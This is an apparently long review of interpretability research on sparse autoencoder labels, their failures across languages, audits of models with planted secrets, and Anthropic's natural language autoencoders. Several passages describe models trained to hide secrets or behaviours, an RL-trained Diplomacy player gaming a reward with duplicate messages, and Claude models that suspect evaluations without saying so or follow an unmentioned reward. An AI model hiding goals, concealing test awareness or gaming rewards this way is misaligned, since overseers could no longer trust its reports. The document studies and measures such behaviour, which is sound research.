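| Ratio, Cyrillic ÷ Latin | 1.02 (0.91–1.12) | 1.11 (1.01–1.20) | 1.17 (1.09–1.26) | 1.35 (1.23–1.48) |

In layer 53, the features missed Serbian about four times as often as reworded English. In layer 16, they detected Serbian equally well in the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, but the gap between the two grew with depth. One feature in layer 40, labelled "Olympic athletes", fired on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. Some features fired on the Cyrillic version but not the Latin one, including one labelled "diseases and conditions"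 that missed only the Latin version.

The difference between alphabets doesn't seem to depend on the labeller or the topic. In layer 53, the ratio was 1.36 with labels by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 1.35 with labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cyrillic did worse in every group of topics. Smaller Gemma models showed the same trend. In the deepest layer tested of the 1-billion-parameter version, the features missed 54% of the Serbian sentences but only 6% of the reworded English ones.

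Karne suggests that features work best on the kinds of text that were most common in training. English accounts for 40–45% of web pages, Russian for 6–7% and Serbian for less than 0.3%, and Serbian websites use the Latin alphabet more than the Cyrillic. This order fits the suggestion, but Karne had no direct measure of Gemma's training data. Tokenization is another possible cause, since Serbian takes about 2.3 tokens per word in Cyrillic and 2.0 in Latin. The difference in token counts explained only about 3% of the variation in how much the feature sets overlapped, but Karne did not repeat this check for the misses.

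### The choice of features and sentences

Karne's selection probably makes the labels look better than they are. It excludes features that respond to a topic only in English, so a topic label picked at random from Neuronpedia might do worse in Serbian.

The selection also exaggerates the gap between languages, because the features were chosen using close variants of the reworded English and original Russian sentences but not of the Serbian ones. Karne therefore treats the cross-language figures as upper bounds. The comparison between alphabets is fairer because neither Serbian version was used in the selection.

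A more serious problem is that the selection didn't require the label to fit the sentence. Karne examined 60 of the misses by hand. The label described the feature's top passages at least partly in 92% of them, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in the missed sentence in only 58% (46–70%). For example, one feature labelled "emergency preparedness" had fired on an English sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. That label is wrong about the English sentence and gives no reason to expect the feature to fire on the Serbian one. The check covered only misses, so it can't show how often a label that fits its sentence fails in Serbian.

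The miss rates also hardly depended on the labels. When Karne restored the labels that the filter had removed, the confidence intervals overlapped at every layer. The test therefore mostly measures how consistently the features behave, and the labels' main fault is that they don't show where that consistency ends.

Some misses may be less serious than they appear. Karne looked only at the last token, so a feature that fired on the Serbian word for "skier" but not on the last token would count as a miss. Another feature may also have fired in its place. The features were still useful in Serbian, since in layer 53 they fired on 65% of the Cyrillic translations but on less than 4% of unrelated Cyrillic sentences.

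Still, the misses matter to anyone who uses a label to monitor a model. If a feature labelled "violent content" behaved like the average feature in layer 53, it would miss about 7 of every 100 reworded English texts and 35 of every 100 in Serbian Cyrillic. A lack of activation would be much weaker evidence that a text was harmless in Serbian than in English, and a user could not tell this from the label.

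### Testing a feature on text like its own examples

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured a feature's consistency separately from its label's accuracy by not using the label. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages on which the feature fired, with the active tokens marked, and asked it to write new passages that shared what the examples had in common. The feature's sensitivity is the share of ten new passages on which it fires.

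Like Bricken and colleagues, they use "sensitivity" for something close to precision, whereas EleutherAI used it for recall. It isn't exactly precision, because the new passages come from examples instead of an explanation. A feature can have a sensitivity of 1 and a label that is far too broad.

Most of the 2,061 features that Tian and colleagues tested in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B did well. Of the 1,347 with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on no more than half of the new passages written by GPT-4.1-mini, including 23 that fired on no more than a fifth. To check whether the passages were at fault, the researchers mixed 62 that had failed to activate their features with real examples and unrelated text. Human judges, who did not know which was which, called 79% of the failed passages and 83% of the real examples indistinguishable from the feature's examples.

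These figures probably overstate how sensitive the features are. Tian and colleagues kept only features that fired at least 15 times in 2 million tokens and still fired on at least 90% of their examples when those were cut to about 21 tokens. For SAEs with a million features, this excluded 79% of the features examined, including many that are rare or need a long context. Among the remaining features, average sensitivity still fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million.

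One reason may be feature absorption, in which a general feature for mathematics, for example, can fail to fire on a passage about algebra because a more specific algebra feature fires instead. In SAEs that keep only a fixed number of the highest activations on each token, a slight rewording can also push a feature just below the cutoff and set it to zero. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) found that failures on rewordings in such SAEs were concentrated in rare features, and that a feature's distance from the cutoff helped to predict them. The Gemma SAEs in Karne's study give each feature its own threshold, so competition for a fixed number of places can't explain the Serbian misses.

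In early trials, Tian and colleagues also added automatic descriptions to the prompt, and the new passages became less likely to activate the features. They attribute this to descriptions that were too general or imprecise. A reader who has only the label may therefore have a worse idea of what activates a feature than a reader who has seen the examples.

### Explanations taken to other hospitals

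Explanations did better in a medical project, although the test was easier. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the vectors that three models produce for abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared 20 patients for whom a feature was highly active with 20 for whom it was not, and explained how the first group differed. To test the explanation, the researchers had a language model sort 40 new patients into the same two groups, telling it that each contained 20. An explanation passed if the model sorted at least 30 patients correctly.

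Of the features from radiology reports, 88.6% passed on new patients at the hospital where the researchers had trained the SAEs. At a community hospital, 76.6% of the explanations held, and at the Mayo Clinic, in another state, 86.7% did. The SAEs and explanations stayed the same, so this is good evidence that most of the explanations did not depend on one hospital's patients or reporting style.

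Luck is not a plausible explanation, since random sorting into two groups of 20 would pass only about 0.2% of the time. But 75% accuracy is a lenient threshold for a feature that is rarely active. If a feature were highly active in 20 of 1,000 patients, someone using its explanation at that error rate would find 15 of them and wrongly pick out 245 others. The test included no deliberately chosen near misses, and Holland and colleagues explained only features that predicted some future disease. A new hospital is also a smaller change than a new language.

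An explanation can hold in new data even when other findings about the feature do not. The explanation "metastatic disease" passed testing at every hospital. At the first hospital, the feature was associated with 32 later diagnoses. Of these associations, 26 held at the community hospital but none held at the Mayo Clinic, probably because doctors there record diagnoses differently.

The explanations of features from CT images did much worse, with 52.5% passing. Gemini received the accompanying reports but not the images, so it could describe only what radiologists had written down. One feature failed this test, but radiologists who looked at the scans recognised severely distended, fluid-filled bowel loops, which the reports did not consistently mention.

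### How far a label from one corpus reaches

Researchers had evidence of this problem before language models wrote explanations. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied the 768 numbers, which they call neurons, in the final state of the language model BERT. In a collection of Quora questions, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia they began with dates, and in novels they described characters taking things out of a briefcase, pocket or coat, so each collection alone would have suggested a clear but different label.

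Bolukbasi and colleagues examined 25 BERT neurons on four text datasets and found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron. Random directions in BERT's internal state produced patterns about as often as neurons did. A clear pattern in one dataset is therefore weak evidence that a unit has a single meaning, and the researchers recommend testing on several datasets.

A label based on a narrow set of examples can also miss how widely a feature fires. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes a feature whose 45 examples on Neuronpedia mostly showed the English word "the". When tested on the model's whole vocabulary, the feature fired on 22 tokens, none of which appeared in the examples. These tokens, together with related words in Italian, French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew, suggested that the feature responds to expressions of location in many languages.

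A feature that fires reliably across languages may not have the same function in all of them. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) found 22 features in Gemma models that met a strict test for multilingual translation features, but only one had robust effects when the researchers intervened on it. Testing a label on a wider range of inputs can therefore support broader claims about what activates the feature, but not about what the feature does.

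A label written from one corpus should therefore be read as a claim about when the feature fires on similar text, meaning text in the same languages, scripts and kinds of document. If the explainer was given only the top-activating passages, the claim covers only strong activations. The label may well apply more widely, but that is a hypothesis until someone tests it. The test can be small, as Karne's was, with 300 sentences and their translations.

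## Hypotheses written from a label, an activation size and a peak token

Someone who reuses published labels can run a model on some text, note which features fire, and give a second language model each feature's label, activation size and peak token. The second model then writes a sentence about what the first is representing. That explanation rests on very little evidence, because the second model isn't given the feature's other activations and, in the barest version, isn't given the text either.

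### One word of *Moby Dick*

Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, looks up the features that fire on the word "growing" in the *Moby Dick* phrase "growing grim about the mouth". The features come from Bricken and colleagues' sparse autoencoder for a one-layer model. Grindrod chose this example because only four features contribute noticeably.

| Feature | Generated label, shortened | Activation, as a share of the feature's maximum |
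|---|---|---|
| 347 | "Grow" and its inflections | 45.4% |
| 3962 | First-person pronouns, actions, the passage of time | 15.0% |
| 3139 | Verbs ending in "-ing" | 12.4% |
| 3663 | Physical actions and states involving force or effort | 8.3% |

The last row is a typical record. A language model given only this row might well write that the first model is representing physical effort, though the sentence has nothing to do with physical effort.

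The label is also a generated explanation, written from other passages, so any mistake in it carries over into the hypothesis. Grindrod read the passages that activate feature 3663 most and found phrases such as "his knees flexed" and "her nostrils flared". The feature seems to respond to verbs that go with parts of the body. The narrator's "mouth" cannot explain why the feature activated on "growing", however, because this kind of model processes text from left to right and had not yet reached "mouth". The better label may therefore be right about the strongest activations without explaining this one.

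An activation size means little without the feature's own range. An activation of 6 is near the top for a feature whose maximum is 7, but very weak for one whose maximum is 120. A share of the maximum can also mislead, because most of a feature's activations are weak and 8% of the maximum could still be higher than most of them. Parkhamchuk and Payne's experts found that weak activations often occur on different text from strong ones, so a label written from top passages is least reliable for weak activations. A higher activation also does not mean that more of the labelled concept is present, since explanations predicted activation sizes only weakly in EleutherAI's tests.

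The peak token is a single position, so it doesn't show whether the feature fired once or on thirty tokens, or what text came before. It may also reveal more about the word than about what the model is doing. In *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tried to track which phase of a mathematical solution a model was in, such as setting up the problem or checking the result. When they followed SAE features from token to token, the inferred phase changed at seemingly arbitrary points and mostly reflected individual words.

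### Half right, three times over

A label's recall is the share of its feature's firings that the label fits. If someone knows only that the feature fired and concludes that the labelled concept is present, the probability that they are right equals the recall. GPT-4's best-scoring explanations of GPT-2 neurons had a measured recall of 0.50, so this conclusion would be right half the time.

Hypotheses often combine several labels. "The model is planning to betray an ally and hide it" might rest on features labelled "betrayal", "alliances" and "concealment". If each label is right with probability r and their errors are independent, all n labels are right with probability rⁿ. At r = 0.5, three labels are all right one time in eight.

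| r | One label | Three labels | Five labels | Ten labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The story that connects the labels can also be wrong. All three concepts could be present because the model is processing text about someone else's betrayal. If the story is right half the time and r = 0.5, the whole hypothesis is right one time in sixteen.

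The errors are unlikely to be independent, though. Features that fire on the same token come from the same internal state, an SAE can split one concept among several features, and the same explainer usually writes all the labels. If three labels are each right half the time (r = 0.5) and are always right or wrong together, all three are right half the time, compared with one time in eight if their errors were independent. If their errors tend to occur at different times, the probability that all three are right can drop to zero. For n labels, this probability lies between max(0, 1 − n(1 − r)) and r.

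When labels are supposed to confirm each other, dependent errors have the opposite effect and make the conclusion less likely to be right. Suppose three features are all labelled "deception", each label has a 50% chance of being right, and the conclusion needs only one of them to be right. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one label is right is 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%. If the errors always coincide, the chance stays at 50%, and the second and third labels add nothing. A long list of similar labels can therefore look like much stronger evidence than it is.

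### Guessing planted secrets

Two projects have measured how much SAE features help a language model to guess what another model is hiding, using secrets that the researchers had planted. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to act on a secret, such as a keyword or the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. A smaller model then had to guess the secret. To choose which active features to use as clues, the researchers gave each feature the score

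(average activation at the chosen tokens) × log(1/d)

where d is how often the feature fires in general. With natural logarithms, a feature with an activation of 40 that fires on one token in ten scores 92. One with an activation of 15 that fires on one token in 10,000 scores 138. This keeps common features from crowding out rare ones, but it doesn't correct for features whose activations are always large.

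The SAE clues consistently improved the guesses, but they helped less than simpler methods that needed no access to the model's internal state, such as starting the model's answer with "My secret is:" and letting it continue.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) set a harder task with 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. Giving the agent the 50 most active SAE features at each token, on 50 general prompts, helped little for any type of model, even though the researchers had removed tokens whose features shared no theme. A tool that wrote varied openings for the model to complete raised the success rate to 58.0%.

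The two results probably differ because of what the guesser already knew. Cywiński and colleagues told their guesser what kind of secret to look for, and when the secret was gender, there were only two possible answers, so a few suggestive features could be enough. The agent in *AuditBench* had to work out which of many features mattered. Sheshadri and colleagues list trouble telling signal from noise among the main reasons agents fail to benefit from such tools.

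### Hypotheses about a Diplomacy player

Most uses of labels have no known answer to check against, unlike tests with planted secrets. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested hypotheses about a change that nobody had planted. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, to train Qwen3-235B-A22B to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers negotiate, form alliances and sometimes betray each other. They then used 900 game transcripts from 25 successive training batches to find out how the model's behaviour had changed.

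They generated hypotheses in three ways:

- **Summaries.** Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised each game and then each batch. Claude Opus 4.5 read the batch summaries and wrote 14 hypotheses, such as that the player increasingly used peace proposals to mask an attack.
- **Single SAE features.** The researchers ran the transcripts through another model, Gemma 3 27B, with an SAE of 262,000 features. They looked for features whose activation on the player's own text rose or fell over training, and had a language model describe these features and rate how interesting they were.
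- **Groups of features.** A language model grouped the more interesting features by behaviour and wrote one hypothesis for each group. Four features, including ones for Napoleon, empire and royal titles, became the hypothesis that the player increasingly adopted an imperial persona.

The SAE was trained on Gemma's activations, so these features reflect how Gemma processes the text of the games. They are not evidence of what the player was representing.

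To test whether a hypothesis was useful, the researchers took two 250-token samples, one from the first five batches and one from the last five. Three language models judged which sample came later, once without the hypothesis and once with it. For features and groups, the sample expected to show the behaviour came from a place where the feature had fired. A hypothesis passed if it made the judges significantly more accurate (p < 0.05). A useless hypothesis would pass about one time in forty.

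Three developers of the Diplomacy training environment also rated hypotheses as helpful or not and clear or not, without knowing how each had been generated.

| Source | Passed the test | Rated helpful | Rated clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 3 of 14 (21%) | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Single SAE features | 9 of 20 (45%) | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Groups of SAE features | 26 of 29 (90%) | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The summaries' hypotheses got the best ratings but did worst in the test, so experts evidently can't tell by reading hypotheses which ones will be useful. The test also put the summaries at a disadvantage, because many of their hypotheses concern strategy over a whole game, which a 250-token sample may not show.

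The pass rates are uncertain. With 14 hypotheses, the true rate for summaries could be from about 5% to 51%. The paper lists two single-feature hypotheses that raised accuracy by 35 and 32 points but did not pass. Gains that large would have been significant on 50 pairs of samples, the number the paper gives. The researchers must have tested these hypotheses on fewer pairs or applied a stricter standard, so the 90% may not be comparable with the 45% and 21%. In a separate comparison, the average gain was about eight points for both summaries and features.

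### Hypotheses in people's hands

Yan and colleagues repeated the test with 32 volunteers, using 12 hypotheses from groups of features and six from summaries. Each person judged five pairs of samples without a hypothesis and then the same pairs with one. Without a hypothesis, they judged correctly about 48% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

Seven of the 12 feature hypotheses improved people's accuracy, as did one of the six summary hypotheses. The best hypothesis, that the player increasingly divides the map into "your area" and "my area", raised accuracy by 52 points. The worst, that the player struggles less with its tools, lowered it by 48. On average, the feature hypotheses raised accuracy by about 9 points and the summary hypotheses lowered it by about 16. The paper concludes that even features that seem helpful may be "worse than useless" to people.

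The results for individual hypotheses are very noisy, since the study collected only 277 answers, or about 15 per hypothesis. The hypothesis about switching to foreign languages raised the language models' accuracy by 34 points but lowered people's by 28. Several of the pairs shown to people contained no foreign language, so the hypothesis gave them nothing to look for in those pairs. Guessing should still have made them right 50% of the time, but they were right only 20% of the time, so bad luck probably played a part.

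The researchers also added ten of the group hypotheses to an untrained player's instructions. The player averaged a score of 43.65 over ten games with the hypotheses and 38.20 over ten games without them, a gain of 14.2%. The reported p-value of 0.006 seems too low. If the published spreads are standard deviations, that value corresponds to 20 games per condition, and ten games would give about 0.06. The gain is still encouraging, but it doesn't show which of the ten hypotheses helped.

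One finding has better support because the researchers checked it with a simple text search. Some features indicated that the player was sending duplicate messages, which earned a small reward in training. While reading these passages, the researchers noticed that the player was also writing duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. The search confirmed both behaviors.

### Descriptions tested on the data of interest

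Yan and colleagues tested whether hypotheses were useful, which is not the same as testing whether the labels fit the features. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, tests the fit on the kind of text a researcher wants to apply the labels to. The method is meant for data such as open-ended survey answers. An SAE turns each answer into a list of ones and zeros recording whether each feature fired anywhere in it. Carlson ignores activation sizes because their meaning is not well understood.

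The researcher then looks for features that fire more often in one group of respondents than in another. With thousands of features, many will differ by chance. In Carlson's example, an experimental treatment affects 100 of 10,000 concepts. Testing each concept at the 5% level would produce about 495 false discoveries. Even if it also found all 100 real effects, 83% of the discoveries would be false. Carlson's procedure limits the probability of k or more false discoveries. It uses resampling to estimate how the results for different features vary together, so it doesn't have to assume that they are independent.

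Only the selected features get descriptions. An explainer writes each one from the ten answers in the dataset on which the feature is most active. Ready-made labels would be cheaper, but Carlson warns that they are usually poor on data unlike the SAE's training text. Carlson then scores the description by detection on m answers that the researcher had set aside at the start. If the scorer is right on a share θ of them, the standard error is

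√(θ(1 − θ)/m)

With 120 such answers, a score of 0.75 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.67 to 0.83. The score estimates how well one description works on one population, which is what someone using the label on that population needs to know. A weak scorer lowers the score, so a better scorer might do better with the same description. Keeping the best of several descriptions requires a further correction, which would have applied to the agent that reworded one explanation 45 times.

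Carlson reanalysed an experiment in which some people had read an account that blamed inflation on pent-up demand after the pandemic. The data had 758 answers and 5,420 features. The method found 162 features that the account had made more or less common, with at most a 5% chance that five or more were false discoveries. One, described as words like "consumer", "demand" and "spending", increased by nearly as much as the category that the original researchers had coded by hand, which rose 37.8 percentage points. Another, described as words expressing greed or entitlement, suggested an effect that the original categories had missed. The analysis took minutes on one graphics processor, and the explainer cost only cents.

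The main weakness is the choice of score. Carlson counts a description as good if its accuracy is above 0.75, but accuracy overstates the quality of descriptions of rarely active features. This matters less for the largest effects, which involve fairly common features. For rare features, precision and recall would be much better measures, and Carlson shows how to calculate confidence intervals for both.

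### Cheaper evidence first

The easiest thing to add to a label, an activation size and a peak token is the passage itself, with every token on which the feature fired, because whoever ran the model already has it. In the *Moby Dick* example, reading the sentence would be enough to reject "physical effort".

Recording each feature's activation range also takes little storage, only a few numbers per feature. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) divides each feature's activations into quantiles and marks a token only if its activation is more than 10% of the feature's maximum. By that rule, feature 3663 would not have counted as active on "growing".

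The next step is to check the label against the feature's evidence, which takes a few calls to a language model. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) describes such an audit for features that raise or lower a model's score for a particular word. GPT-5.6 Sol classified 91 features from their top 20 tokens, without seeing their labels, and three runs agreed on 93.4% of them. Agreement between runs of one model shows only that its judgement is consistent, so one of the paper's authors also compared the labels with the tokens. A feature for "happy" and "happily" contributed slightly to the score for "guilty" in a prompt about a jury. The audit did not count it as relevant, whereas a model asked to explain every active feature might have invented a reason for it.

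These checks can eliminate bad hypotheses, but testing an explanation requires making predictions on new text. The hypothesis should therefore cover when the feature will not fire as well as when it will, as Han and colleagues required in their agent's prompt. The test can be small. Dugan and colleagues wrote each description from 10 documents and tested it on 50 by having a language model predict how active the feature was on each. They kept only features whose predicted and real quantiles correlated at 0.7 or higher. On one set of unfamiliar texts, this filtering left the F1 of one AI-text detector unchanged at 92.2% but lowered another's from 88.9% to 80.9%. Including near misses would make the test harder with little extra work.

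Intervention takes the most work, and it has to change the process that the hypothesis is about. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) built a monitor that uses SAE features to predict whether an AI agent needs to call an external tool, such as a search. They call their generated labels "brief interpretability anchors" rather than definitive names. For one model, setting the ten most important features to zero reversed four of the monitor's ten predictions. But this changed only the monitor's input and did not affect the agent, so the experiment shows what the monitor relies on, as they point out. Testing a hypothesis about what makes the agent call a tool would require changing the features while the agent is running.

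## Explanations by models trained to read activations

Almost all the explainers described so far worked from text, such as the passages on which a feature fires or a label written by another model. A language model can also be trained to read another model's activations and describe them in English. The best-known system of this kind is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published in May 2026. Its explanations have led researchers to real faults in Claude models, although most of the specific details in the explanations are false.

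### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder explains a target model's state at one token and one layer. This state is a long list of numbers. An SAE would typically break it down into dozens of active features, but the autoencoder describes the whole list at once. Its explanation is therefore not a label for any feature, and one can't measure its precision or recall in the usual way, because no single unit is expected to fire whenever the explanation fits.

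The system consists of two language models that start as copies of the target. One, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt in which the state h takes the place of a token, and writes an explanation of four or five short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the explanation and produces a list of numbers ĥ that should match h. For the Claude models, the state usually came from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

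At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it was never trained on such numbers in place of a token. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start, in which they cut texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model must be thinking about at each point to predict what follows. They then train the verbalizer to produce Claude's summary from the state, and the reconstructor to produce the state from the summary. Claude is given only the text, so its summaries are educated guesses about the state.

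Next comes reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes an explanation, the reconstructor turns it back into numbers, and the verbalizer gets the reward −‖h − ĥ‖², which rises as the reconstruction gets closer. (In practice, the researchers use a logarithmic version.) The reconstructor learns to reduce the same error. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it learned from Claude. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

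1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average state, and E is an average over many states. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The autoencoders typically reached 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end. At 0.7, the typical error is still about 55% (√0.3) of the error from guessing the average.

The reward doesn't depend on whether the explanation is true, or even readable. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the variance explained went up. The two models could also develop a private code that looks like English, but the researchers found little sign of one. Paraphrasing the explanations, reordering them or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly.

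### From rabbit to mouse

To test whether the explanations have anything to do with what the model does next, the researchers edited them. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it completed with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the explanation already mentioned a rabbit many times. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference Δ between the results, and added it to the state at the line break:

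h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the size of the push relative to the state itself.

The edit worked about half the time. With α at 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though some of the lines made little sense. A push half the size of the whole state is strong. The edited text also contained "mouse", so the push may simply have made that word more likely. Replacing the state with the reconstruction of the edited explanation did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme, but it worked consistently on the older Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning.

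Another experiment avoids the problem with "mouse". A system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward, while the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations at one token of the prompt, and the resulting push made odd answers much more common. A random push had a smaller effect. The edit did not supply the answer, so the model apparently used the changed information to choose one. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to recur through Anthropic's public interface.

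### Leads that other evidence confirmed

Researchers have mainly used the explanations to decide what to investigate. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. When one user who mentioned vodka got a reply in Russian, the explanations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". In four other transcripts, the explanations made similarly early references to Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they later found such examples in the training data.

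In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool. An attribution graph, the kind of evidence used in the Dallas experiment, supported this. It showed that features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the question. The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive anyone, but the graph does not support this further conclusion.

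These results support the explanations because the training data and the graph could have contradicted them. But the cases were selected, so they don't show how often such a lead is wrong.

Explanations are harder to confirm when they suggest that a model suspects a test without mentioning it. The researchers generated explanations for 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as test-aware if any explanation referred to an evaluation. On ten of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as test-aware, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced suspicion. The rate rose when the researchers pushed the model's state towards test awareness and fell when they pushed it away. It also tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic.

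For comparison, two of 50 ordinary coding sessions qualified. With a sample that small, the true rate could be as high as about 14%, so a rate just above 5% in an evaluation is weak evidence of suspicion. The method can also miss suspicion. In a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the explanations indicated awareness less often than the model's own words did, and some explanations of tokens next to an explicit statement of suspicion didn't mention it.

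### How often the claims are false

Many claims in an explanation are about the text the target model was reading, so anyone with the text can check them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract such claims from explanations of Opus 4.6's activations and judge them.

| Kind of claim | Example | Supported by the text |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text concerns historical records of Korea's Joseon dynasty | 64% |
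| Named entity | The text mentions a historical figure named Jungjong | 28% |
| Specific detail | The text contains a particular quotation | 24% |

Most of the false claims were related to the text. For example, one explanation for a passage about Korean historical records named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the annals of the Joseon dynasty, which the passage did not mention. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so the researchers look for recurring themes in the explanations and give little weight to any single detail.

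With more training, the variance explained rose but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Variance explained is also a poor guide when comparing models, since the autoencoder for Opus 4.6 explained less variance than those for two smaller Claude models but did best on four of five tests of how informative its explanations were.

The table covers only claims about the text. Nobody has a comparable figure for claims about what the model is planning or suspects, because there is nothing to check those claims against.

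### A warm start on false statements

If the reward favoured true explanations, an autoencoder that began by writing false ones should learn to correct them. A separate group of researchers tested this in 2026 on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using the code that Anthropic had released. They warm-started one autoencoder on the usual summaries and another on statements Claude had written to be related to the text but entirely false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile pictures, for example, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century.

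Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the explanations that both autoencoders generated for 1,000 new texts. The table gives the share of claims it rated plausible, meaning true of the text.

| Warm start | Variance explained after warm start | Variance explained at the end | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual summaries | 61% | 70% | 21% | 7.6% |
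| False statements | 33% | 68% | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders ended up almost equally good at reconstruction, although one made about ten times as many plausible claims as the other. Reinforcement learning also made the normal autoencoder less truthful, whereas the rate found for Claude stayed flat.

One reason is that the false explanations were still partly true, since Claude nearly always quoted the end of the text correctly, even when told to make everything up. An autoencoder whose summaries covered only the end of the text reached 67%, so the rest of an explanation may add very little to the score. The reconstructor could also learn to use consistent mistakes. For example, if explanations reliably said "Portuguese fishing villages" in place of Latin American crafts, the reconstructor could use that phrase as well as the correct one.

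Other runs were more reassuring. In one, every summary ended with a call for the destruction of Carthage. The verbalizer dropped the sentence within the first 100 of about 780 training steps, presumably because it took up space without helping the reconstruction. When Claude instead wrote a love of Carthage into each summary, only 0.6% of explanations still mentioned the city after 200 steps. Training therefore removes inventions that are the same for every state, but those that vary with the state can survive because they help to tell states apart.

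Qwen2.5-7B is small, and even its normal autoencoder made far fewer true claims than the one for Opus 4.6, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to Claude. But they show that an autoencoder can explain most of the variance even when its explanations are almost entirely false.

### Identification and description

Anthropic's public announcement described the method as turning Claude's thoughts into text, but Šekrst and Geld argue that successful reconstruction cannot support such a claim. The reconstructor can rebuild a state from text that identifies it, even if the text doesn't correctly describe what the state does. Their example is an explanation that a state fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough to identify the state. If the explanation instead described the model as estimating the reader's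 social class, the score would change only as much as the new wording changed the reconstruction, regardless of which account was true.

Šekrst and Geld find support in an experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who deleted single claims from explanations and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more harm than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text did more harm than deleting unrelated false ones. Šekrst and Geld take this to mean that the score reflects closeness to the right subject rather than truth itself, and that true claims do best because they are usually closest. The results were noisy, but the Qwen experiment supports the same interpretation.

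The editing experiments are the best reply, because they test an explanation against the model's behaviour. Changing "reward" to "penalty" shifted the answers in the predicted direction, so the state must have influenced the choice. Šekrst and Geld accept this but point out that it doesn't show what the state is. It could be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards certain answers, and the same edit could shift any of these.

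Another problem is that the experiments test the direction that the reconstructor derives from the edit, which might work even if the original explanation were false. A reconstructor that has learned to turn "mouse" into the right numbers might push the model towards mice from any starting point. A useful control would be to edit claims known to be false, such as the quotations of a nonexistent earlier line in some explanations of the couplet. If those edits steered the model equally well, successful steering would be poor evidence that the original claim was true.

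The argument is a convincing criticism of the reconstruction score. It is much weaker in the Russian case, where the training data provided independent evidence. It applies most strongly to claims about whether a model suspects it is being tested, because nobody can look up the answer. The rate of explanations that mention suspicion of a test would also have risen and fallen as it did if the model's internal state had only tracked how artificial the prompts looked.

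For such claims, Šekrst and Geld propose editing the doubtful clause and checking whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support the clause. If it does, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and compare its behaviour with what the clause predicts.

### What the input text already tells

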